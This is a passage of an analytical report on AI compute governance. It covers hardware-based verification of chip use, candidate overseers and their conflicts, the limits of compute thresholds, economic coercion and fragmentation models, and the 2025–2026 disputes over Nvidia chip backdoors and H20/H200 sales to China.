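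FlexHEG is still a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop the technology. Full versions would mostly require new chips, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

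### How close the proposals are to use

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. The table applies these ratings to the four proposals.

| Proposal | Layer it uses | New hardware? | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of computing use | Framework or driver; firmware or chip for protected readings | Not for cooperative users; probably for monitoring owners who might cheat | Recognising training: deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion. Counting operations securely on the chip: requires R&D |
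| Customer checks | The cloud provider's billing and access systems | No | Usage records and cutting off access: deployable. Identity checks: near-term |
| Operating licences | Firmware, or circuits in the chip | Not for the firmware version, if the chip has the right security features | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor and enclosure | Yes, apart from partial versions | Requires R&D |

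The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published literature, and companies may have made progress in private. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms inside the chip, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. For the next few years, an overseer would therefore have to rely mainly on cloud records, contracts and inspections.

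### Who could act as overseer?

A government, a chip supplier, a cloud provider and a lab would each bring different powers and interests to the job.

| Overseer | Authority | Information | Conflicts of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Can bind every company within its jurisdiction | Little of its own; relies on reports and inspections | Trade, military and diplomatic goals |
| Chip supplier | Licence terms, signed firmware, support and future sales | Readings from chips enrolled in its monitoring service | Earns more when customers train more; may own shares in them |
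| Cloud provider | Contracts, and the ability to cut off access | Customers' identities, chip-hours and the likely type of work | Earns money from labs, and may invest in them or compete with them |
| Lab | Full control of its own runs | The model, the data, the test results and the plans | Would have to delay its own products |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) favours government oversight because competition may push companies to release models before they have assessed the risks. But governments have other goals. An administration that could switch off AI chips might use that power as a bargaining tool, as the US did with chip-design software in 2025, and countries that import chips would have good reason to resist it.

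Petrie's 2024 paper argues that chipmakers should not decide who gets an operating licence, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. The conflict of interest is greater when a supplier owns part of its customer. AMD's deal with Anthropic includes an investment in the lab, so blocking a training run could reduce both AMD's chip sales and the value of its stake in the lab. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chipmakers also have a commercial reason to monitor customers, since it would help them enforce terms such as Nvidia's ban on gaming cards in data centres. A supplier might therefore welcome monitoring that it could also use to protect its prices.

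Cloud providers have conflicting incentives. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers also compete with it, so a supplier that stopped an Anthropic run would lose revenue but hold back a rival. Others could reasonably suspect its motives whether it acted or not, so it would need clear rules, set by someone else, about when to intervene.

A lab knows far more about its models than any outsider, and it could start without new laws or chips. For example, its safety team could control the permission that releases each new block of computing for a large run. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, suggest something similar for AI agents already in use. In their full scheme, people affected by an agent pay to support or oppose its operation, and the result determines how much computing a signed licence releases. They say a lab could use a simpler version as an internal checkpoint.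 But the lab's managers can overrule an internal checkpoint unless someone outside the company also has to approve each release.

In the most plausible arrangement, a government would set the rules and decide disputed cases, while suppliers and cloud providers would hand over records and carry out decisions. The lab would give auditors access to the model. The government would still depend on companies for most of its information, so it would need inspectors who could check their reports.

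### Counting operations does not measure danger

All four proposals can help count operations or control access to computing, but the number of operations is only a rough guide to risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" for large training runs and calls computing thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". It argues for using thresholds rather than tests of dangerous abilities to trigger a pause, because regulators can apply a threshold before the model exists and tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

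However, a model can become more capable without another large training run. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to teach a smaller model that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is less than 10²⁴ operations, or a tenth of the EU's threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when people use it, which adds nothing to the training total.

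Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by half each year, then after t years

computing needed = computing needed today ÷ 2ᵗ

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover more and more harmless research. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a set level of general performance with less computing than earlier models needed.

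Operation counts are therefore most useful for choosing which developers to examine. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so an overseer could ask each of them for test results, safety plans and access for auditors. Someone would still have to study a model to judge whether it was dangerous.

### A rule would have to cover every stack

A check built into CUDA would miss much of the computing that matters. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind accounted for about a quarter of the computing that the five leading US labs used in December 2025, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses chips from four suppliers. Suppose a lab used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on TPUs for a model's main training and another 6 × 10²⁵ on Nvidia GPUs to refine it. The total, 1.4 × 10²⁶, would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶, but Nvidia's records would show only the 6 × 10²⁵ run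 on its GPUs.

An overseer would have to add up the work on every kind of chip:

total operations = operations on Nvidia + operations on TPUs + operations on Trainium + operations on AMD

The sum also requires a common unit. Modern accelerators perform many more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so a rule has to define whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. US export rules address this for chips by multiplying speed by the number of bits, but a threshold that only counts operations ignores the difference.

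Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American, so one US law could impose the same duties on all of them. The technical work would be harder because, as Monfared and colleagues note, there is no standard way to take measurements across different accelerators. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier only on Nvidia GPUs, so researchers would have to collect new recordings from other chips before anyone could rely on it for those chips. Google would also be reporting on itself, since it designs the TPUs, runs the cloud and trains the models.

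Customer checks are easier to adapt to this variety, because a provider can convert chip-hours into operations for any chip whose speed it knows. Another approach is to measure electricity outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around a GPU's power cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to it. The monitoring program was trained on the current during idle time and inference, and it flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways.

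The result depends on the operator not training a model during the initial recording, which could teach the program to treat training as normal. An inspector would probably also need new recordings for each kind of chip. But the sensor doesn't rely on software from Nvidia or any other supplier, so a lab couldn't avoid it just by moving its code off CUDA.

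## Why might using the leverage weaken it?

A lab or a country is more likely to move to another stack after someone has used its dependence against it. Political scientists and economists have studied this in banking and trade, where the United States has exploited its central position for much longer than it has in AI.

### Watching a network and cutting others off

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how ordinary business decisions can give a government power over foreigners. A bank wants to use the messaging system that other banks already use, so international payments come to depend heavily on one organisation, SWIFT. A government with legal authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone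 else. The government can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government that has a hub also needs suitable laws and agencies to use it. The US and its allies could watch financial messages and cut countries off from financial messaging. The US could also watch much internet traffic, but had no legal means of making American internet companies exclude other countries.

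The US is well placed to deny access to accelerators because it has jurisdiction over Nvidia and already controls chip exports. It is less able to monitor how they are used than it is to monitor bank payments. A payment message has to pass through the hub to work, but a GPU can run for years without contacting Nvidia. Monitoring through Fleet Intelligence therefore depends on cooperation that a nervous customer might withdraw.

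Farrell and Newman expected other states to respond, because they thought states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. When the US excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China's government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. After Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman thought that losing allies would do damage faster than losing rivals, because West European countries are the most likely to control important hubs or be able to build their own.

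### A model of coercion and fragmentation

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents this argument mathematically. Its basic model concerns financial services, where, as with CUDA, each user benefits when others use the same system.

The model has one dominant state and many other countries. Each government begins by setting taxes, subsidies or restrictions that affect whether its companies use the dominant state's service or a home alternative. The dominant state then makes every foreign company an offer: meet certain demands, such as a payment or a change in what it buys, or lose access. A company accepts if

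V − T ≥ V₀

where V is what its business is worth with access, T is the cost of the demands, and V₀ is what the business would be worth without access. The most the dominant state can demand is V − V₀, and this gap is its power. It can widen the gap by improving its own service or by weakening the alternative, for instance by pressing customers to use less of it. The target's government wants the opposite, a higher V₀.

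Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's companies are worth $100 billion with the dominant foreign service. If they rely on it for years and neglect the home alternative, they would be worth only $50 billion after a cut-off. The dominant state can therefore demand $50 billion, leaving them with $50 billion. If the government had banned the foreign service from the start, the home alternative would have had more users and the companies would be worth $60 billion. The country is better off with the ban, even though it destroys $40 billion of value and leaves the dominant state with nothing.

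In the basic model every country makes this choice, and all of them end up worse off than if no country could coerce another. They overinvest in alternatives because each government counts the security it gains but ignores the harm to everyone else. Each country that leaves the shared system makes it less useful to the remaining members, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

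The dominant state can gain more by limiting how much it takes. If it could bind itself to take only 20% of the $100 billion, the country would keep $80 billion by using the shared service, compared with $60 billion at home. The dominant state would collect $20 billion instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a sufficiently modest limit leaves both sides better off than no limit, and they suggest this is one reason powerful states set up international organisations. But a promise alone isn't enough, because once the country depends on the service, the dominant state will be tempted to take the full $50 billion.

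The basic model predicts total fragmentation because it is so simple, and the general version predicts only a tendency toward fragmentation. The model also assumes a single dominant state that takes as much as it can. An overseer that only wanted to know where chips are would ask for much less, and honest customers might well agree to it.

A target doesn't have to replace everything to become much safer. In the kind of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, losing an input multiplies the cost of the whole bundle of inputs by

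(1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (ε − 1))

where s is the share of spending that went to the lost input and ε measures how easily buyers can swap one input for another. With ε = 3, losing a supplier that had 95% of the spending multiplies the cost by about 4.5, while losing one that had 85% multiplies it by about 2.6. A drop from 50% to 40% makes far less difference (1.4 to 1.3). A dominant supplier's leverage may therefore shrink quickly when the first usable rival appears, well before the rival is as good.

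### When a substitute is worth building

A single buyer's decision comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose a company would lose $50 billion if the US cut it off, believes this will happen with probability p, and can build a perfect substitute for $20 billion. It should build if the expected loss exceeds the cost:

p × $50 billion > $20 billion, or p > 40%

| Situation | Believed chance of a cut-off | Cost to the company | Builds if the chance exceeds | Decision |
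| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recent threats | 20% | $20 billion | 40% | Keeps buying |
| After a public threat | 50% | $20 billion | 40% | Builds |
| No recent threats, and its government pays $12 billion | 20% | $8 billion | 16% | Builds |

Buyers act on their own estimate of p, so a threat can lead them to build alternatives even if nobody carries it out. The 2025 ban on chip-design software lasted only six weeks, and the threatened controls on "critical software" never took effect, but both gave Chinese companies a reason to raise their estimates.

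The subsidy in the last row moves $12 billion of the substitute's cost to taxpayers without reducing the total. That could be sensible if other domestic companies will use the substitute. Better tools can reduce the total cost. If AI-written kernels cut it from $20 billion to $8 billion, the threshold would fall to 16% without a subsidy.

Once the substitute exists, the US has little left to threaten. Before, it could have demanded concessions worth up to $50 billion. If the substitute turns out to be slower than Nvidia's system, so that a cut-off would still cost the company $10 billion, the most the US can demand is $10 billion. Withdrawing the threat at that point doesn't restore the old position, because the company has already spent the money. (A company that foresaw this weakness would have needed a higher p to start building, 50% instead of 40%, since the substitute saves it only $40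 billion.)

### The 2025 dispute over backdoors

Oversight features can have the same effect as threats, even when the overseer withholds nothing. An export ban stops future deliveries, but a remote off-switch would also put at risk the chips a company already owns. If that raised the possible loss from $50 billion to $80 billion, the company would build at any p above 25%. A location check doesn't directly add to the possible loss, and it may even lower p for a Malaysian cloud company that wants to prove its chips haven't moved. But a buyer who suspects that the check is a step towards an off-switch will respond as it would to an off-switch.

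China's government raised this suspicion publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip to comply with US export rules, but the US had blocked its sale to China in April before allowing it again in July. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which contained that proposal, had not advanced in Congress since May.

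Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. But Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese officials had also sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Governments do something similar in Clayton and colleagues' model, restricting their own companies' use of a foreign product before anyone has withheld it.

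The regulator's motives are hard to judge. China also wants to create demand for its own chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext, but American officials had helped to make it believable. In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) described one in the packaging of a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia GPUs, and others inside the servers. The government had added these devices, and they were not part of the chips' design, but that may not have reassured buyers. *US tracking device claims under lens* (Ma, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, quoted experts who said that such practices undermined trust in American technology.

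Some supporters of chip oversight have also discussed going further. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from a US think tank, suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock down or throttle chips in restricted places. Bill Foster, the congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). There may be good arguments for such a licence, but foreign buyers who hear about it will find it harder to believe that a location check will only be used to verify location.

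### Is a location check like the Clipper Chip?

In August 2025 Nvidia expanded on its denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compared hardware kill switches to the Clipper Chip. The US National Security Agency introduced that chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government read them. Under a system called key escrow, the government could obtain a copy of each chip's decryption key. Researchers found flaws in the design, privacy advocates objected, and the government eventually abandoned the chip. Nvidia argues that any such built-in access creates a single point of failure for attackers to exploit, and that its existence alone makes users trust the product less.

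Critics of the Chip Security Act extended the Clipper Chip comparison to location checks. The Center for AI Safety rejects it because a location check based on response times needs only a software update, the software would have no access to what the chip was computing, and companies would run the checks openly, contacting the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, was new hardware that used secret algorithms and existed so that officials could read messages. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly argues that a chip could confirm its location without sending any other data.

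On the technical question, the supporters have the better argument. A signed reply to a timing message can't decrypt anything or switch anything off. Nvidia used its post mainly to attack kill switches, and it defended software that monitors GPUs with the user's knowledge and consent, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Center for AI Safety quotes that line in support of the bill but leaves out the word "optional". This weakens the quote as support, because the bill would make some form of verification compulsory. Nvidia later moved away from its own standard by announcing in November 2026 that non-US neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence.

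The comparison is stronger as a warning about trust. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but that Nvidia sees the disputes over location checks and over kill switches as the same problem, which is overseas customers' distrust. Those customers can inspect the current monitoring program but not future firmware, so they have to judge what Nvidia might do later under pressure from the US government.

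One way to reassure them would be to have someone other than Nvidia or the government run the system. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers that check locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. In the model's terms, this would be a modest commitment to use the information for one purpose. It might satisfy a company in Singapore, but a Chinese company would probably see an organisation certified by BIS as an arm of the US government.

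Location checks could also protect the leverage if they replaced broader restrictions. The Center for AI Safety argues that a government that can't track chips must block sales to whole regions where smuggling is likely, which pushes those regions towards other suppliers. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that such bans encourage foreign companies to redesign their products without American parts. A little distrust may be acceptable if the checks allow the US to sell to more countries, but if the US adds the checks and keeps the bans, buyers face the disadvantages of both.

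### How partners reacted to the diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tested the patience of countries much friendlier than China. It divided the world into three tiers, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. The top tier, 18 close allies, could buy advanced chips almost freely. The bottom tier, China and other countries under US arms embargoes, could buy none. Nearly everyone else was in the middle, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore. So were Poland and the Baltic states, despite their strong support for US security policy.

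Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, with more for companies that met strict security conditions. That is about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025. The cap would also have allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. CSIS calculated that it equaled about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s.

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that it restricted some EU members, and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing harm to diplomatic relations with middle-tier countries as one reason.

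CSIS predicted that middle-tier countries might develop a "Third Way", a mid-level AI stack of their own that was good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. It also expected the rule to push them towards open models, since the controls on model weights exempted published weights. The rule didn't last long enough to test the prediction properly. Its designers had also been careful not to offend Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which have the companies and skills that a rival stack would most need, and had put all four in the top tier. A bloc of middle-tier countries would have had money and electricity but would have struggled to make the chips without those four, unless it turned to China.

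Still, the rule gave governments that had never expected to be targets a reason to raise their estimate of p. CSIS observed that countries had tolerated American pressure on China, but might reconsider once they saw how easily the US could put the same pressure on them.

### When delay is worth the lost leverage

Defenders of export controls can accept most of this argument and still want to use the leverage, because a threat that a government never carries out protects nothing, and a rival that needs five years to build a substitute is behind during that time. CSIS acknowledged that if the US expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years, it might find it acceptable to anger middle-tier countries.

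Suppose denying chips now is worth b a year to the US and works for D years, until the target has a substitute. Alternatively, the US could save the threat for a crisis in which it would be worth K, with probability q that such a crisis comes while the target is still dependent. Using it now is better if

b × D > q × K

If b is $10 billion a year and D is four years, using the leverage now is worth $40 billion. Saving it for a crisis in which it would be worth $100 billion is better only if q is above 40%.

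The case for acting now is therefore strongest when the target is already committed to building a substitute. Holding back then preserves little leverage, because the dependence will probably end before the crisis comes. If China had decided on self-sufficiency well before October 2022, as defenders of the controls maintain, then q, the chance that the dependence lasts until the crisis, was low from the start. Supporters of continued chip sales generally believe that supplying American chips can still slow China's effort, which would make q higher.

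Delay is also worth more if the next few years matter more than later ones, and much more if the country that gains the time uses it, for example to improve its defences or make its own models safer. But a shortage of chips may cause less delay than it seems to. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, through better algorithms and cheaper computing. On that estimate, a country with a tenth of the computing could match today's leading models in a year or so, or somewhat later if it couldn't buy the cheaper chips. The leading country would have advanced further by then, so the gap might persist, but denying the other country chips would not keep it from any particular capability for long.

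This defence works for denying chips but much less well for monitoring them. An overseer that wants reports on large training runs needs developers to stay on hardware it can monitor for as long as those runs are dangerous, which could be decades. If a government uses up its leverage over chips in a trade dispute this year, the developers who switch to other hardware will also be outside any safety system it tries to set up later.

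## Does continued selling keep China dependent?

If threats push customers to build their own chips, the obvious alternative is to keep selling to them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for this for years, and since 2025 the Trump administration has partly agreed. So far it has not worked well, because the US has twice approved sales of an Nvidia chip to China and both times China's government restricted the purchases. Even unrestricted sales would have done more to maintain Nvidia's revenue from China than to reveal what Chinese developers were doing with the chips.

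### The case for selling

Huang's argument is about who gets the Chinese market if Nvidia doesn't. On 1 December 2026, in prepared remarks for an interview with two House committees, he said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He compared this to "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). (Huawei became one of the world's largest suppliers of 5G network equipment.)

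A protected market would also give CANN the network effects that now favour CUDA, because Huawei's customers would write libraries and train engineers for it. Continued sales would keep that work on CUDA. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

Sales to China could also help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and money that Chinese companies spend on Nvidia can't go to Huawei. In May 2025 Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was effectively closed to American companies. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said at the time, as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

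Huang accepts some limits on sales. In his December testimony to the Senate, he said the US should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The argument for continued selling is probably strongest when combined with controls on chipmaking equipment. China could then buy good American chips but would struggle to make its own, so its developers would have little reason to settle for Huawei's. Huang has an obvious financial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning follows from ordinary network economics and deserves consideration whoever presents it.

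### The case against selling

The main objection is that buyers don't need a chip's maker to keep using it. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares AI chips to generators. A power company can raise its prices or cut off a customer, but a generator's manufacturer can't control how the owner uses the electricity. The owner can also replace the generator later, or run it alongside one from another maker. Similarly, a Chinese lab could train on Nvidia chips today while adapting its software to domestic ones. DeepSeek was already doing roughly this in 2025, depending on American chips for training while preparing to run its models on Chinese ones.

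Just Security also points to Google and Anthropic, which reduced their reliance on CUDA without a government telling them to. Chinese labs, by contrast, have a government that wants them to leave CUDA. Google and Anthropic's experience is good evidence that labs can overcome the software barrier, but they moved to chips that TSMC makes in large numbers with its advanced processes. A Chinese lab that rewrites its software still needs enough good Chinese chips to run it on.

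Selling also gives China computing power now, in exchange for a dependence that might not last. The US approved sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, in place of the much weaker H20. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million would supply nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025.

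Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." In September he argued that a set of restrictions could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which he considers the most important period for the geopolitics of AI. On that view, whether China still buys American chips in 2035 hardly matters.

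Amodei has commercial interests too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who calls Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei also says that slowing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation. Imposing curbs on China and seeking its cooperation are in tension, though some negotiators would say that a larger lead gives the US more to bargain with.

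### A limit that rises with China's own chips

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a compromise called a "rolling technical threshold" in an August 2025 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The US would allow sales of chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China can make in commercially relevant numbers. This would replace the current approach of judging chips by how far they fall below the best US products.

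BIS would set the threshold each year, using an intelligence assessment of China's factories. It would compare chips on four measures that it already uses: total processing performance, performance density (roughly, performance for the area of the chip), the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. A second limit would keep China's total AI computing power at or below 10% of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those it imports. The most the US could sell is then

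permitted sales = 0.1 × US computing − China's own production

The letter says American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025, while the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make at most 200,000. If every chip counted equally, the limit would be 1.4 million, of which China could import 1.2 million. A real calculation would add up the chips' performance and require a decision on whether to include chips that China already owns.

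The proposal is attractive because Huawei would face a slightly better American competitor however much it improved. But buyers would have little reason besides software to choose a chip that is only slightly better. A much better chip would create more dependence but also give Chinese labs more capability. Moolenaar does not specify in his letter how much better "marginal" is, and the trade-off depends on that number.

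The 10% limit also works against the aim of keeping China dependent. If Chinese factories reached 1.4 million chips a year and American deployment stayed the same, permitted sales would fall to zero. The US would therefore withdraw from the market as Huawei became able to supply it, when competition from Nvidia would matter most. That makes sense if the main goal is to limit China's computing power, as Moolenaar's letter suggests it is for him.

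The Commerce Department instead approved the H200, which, according to Tang and Tran, is well above what China could expect to make for itself in the near term. It also set a looser volume limit, capping shipments to China at 50% of equivalent shipments to American users.

### What happened to the H20 and the H200

| Date | United States and Nvidia | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | The US blocks the H20 | |
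| July and August 2025 | The US allows the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Regulators summon Nvidia over alleged backdoors, then discourage companies from buying the chip |
| September to November 2025 | | Regulators reportedly tell large internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and bar foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres |
| December 2025 | President Trump clears the H200 for approved Chinese buyers | |
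| January and February 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 exports | Officials reportedly approve some imports only if the buyer also purchases domestic chips |
| July 2026 | A US official calls shipments so far "trivial" | |
| August 2026 | | Officials let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China | Officials are still withholding approval for large-scale imports |

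The US approved H200 sales to China under unusual conditions. Nvidia had to send the chips from Taiwan to a US testing laboratory before they went to China, which allowed the US to collect a 25% tariff. Exporters also had to certify that the sales wouldn't materially delay American orders.

By July, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" chips had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China then began allowing some imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

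Sales rose in the quarter that ended on 25 October, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200) to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 8% of the million or so that US policy would have allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which fits that estimate. It also reports that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's approval. That number is harder to believe, because at the same price those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either most of them were still unsold or the number is too high.

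On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came in the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement at Trump's request. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes data centre revenue from China. Huang defended sales to China after his return, but his written Senate testimony did not say they would resume.

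Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell steeply over the same period. In May 2025 Huang said it had dropped from 95% to 50% in four years, and by October 2025 he said it was zero. These are rough figures from an interested party, and zero can only refer to legal sales. H200 sales recovered some of this business. If the market was still worth $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, quarterly sales of $2.4 billion would be about 19% of it, and less if the market had grown. With shipments halted, the legal share is presumably falling back towards zero.

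Supporters and opponents of selling can both use these figures. Nvidia had 95% of the market when it could sell freely and lost that share as the US tightened its controls, which fits Huang's argument. But export controls reduce a company's sales directly, so the decline doesn't show that Chinese customers chose to leave. The period after July 2025 is more informative, because the US was again willing to allow sales and much of the resistance came from Beijing.

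### What would have to be true for sales to preserve dependence

Selling can keep China dependent only if its government lets companies buy, and this is the condition that most clearly failed. The H200 was good enough that large Chinese companies wanted it, and the US licensed far more than they received. Selling was supposed to make Nvidia's chips the sensible choice for each buyer, but Beijing can overrule the buyers, and it has accepted slower AI development in the short term to build its own chip industry. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia told investors it couldn't sell every licensed H200 because of Chinese restrictions. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year.

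To keep China dependent, American chips would also have to replace Chinese chips rather than add to them. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys 10,000 H200s takes no business from Huawei and ends up with more computing. The evidence suggests that Huawei can. Chinese companies were short of computing throughout 2026, and factory capacity limited Huawei's output more than demand did. Lutnick's own department expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Some import approvals even helped Huawei and its domestic rivals. Tang and Tran describe reports that officials required minimum purchases of domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio. If that means seven domestic chips for every three foreign ones, a company that wanted 3,000 H200s also had to buy 7,000 Chinese chips.

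This objection is weaker for software than for revenue. A developer with both Nvidia and Huawei chips may still do the important work on Nvidia's and put less effort into fixing Huawei's CANN software. Large, steady Nvidia sales could therefore have slowed Huawei's software even while Huawei sold every chip it made. The sales were never large or steady enough to test this. Portable languages and AI-written kernels would reduce the effect by making code easier to port.

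For continued selling to keep China dependent, buyers would have to expect the supply to last. Otherwise, as in the coercion model, they have reason to build a substitute even while they are buying. Few companies would plan five years of purchases around a supply this uncertain. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US blocked one chip, allowed it again for a share of the revenue, and approved a better one, which Nvidia then stopped shipping. Congress has given buyers little reassurance since. At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

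The claim that sales to China pay for American research holds only if Nvidia is short of money, whether or not China stays dependent. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, of which $2.4 billion, or about 2%, came from China. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. Even a fully open Chinese market, at Huang's figure of $50 billion a year, would have added at most about 11% to that quarter's revenue. Nvidia would welcome the extra money, but it is hard to name a research project it would have to cancel without it. The argument is more serious when applied to Huawei, for which a few billion dollars would matter much more, but it then works only if Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei.

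Huang could fairly reply that nobody has tried his policy. China's resistance may be a response to earlier American controls, and ten years of uninterrupted sales might have kept the 95% share. The record doesn't rule this out. But the US now has to decide whether to reopen sales after a ban, and the record suggests that doing so is not enough to restore the old dependence. Tang and Tran reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, finding that the H200 policy did not appear to be changing China's push for its own AI stack. They expected China to rely on imports temporarily while its own production grew, but import volumes have been small since then.

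### Revenue and oversight

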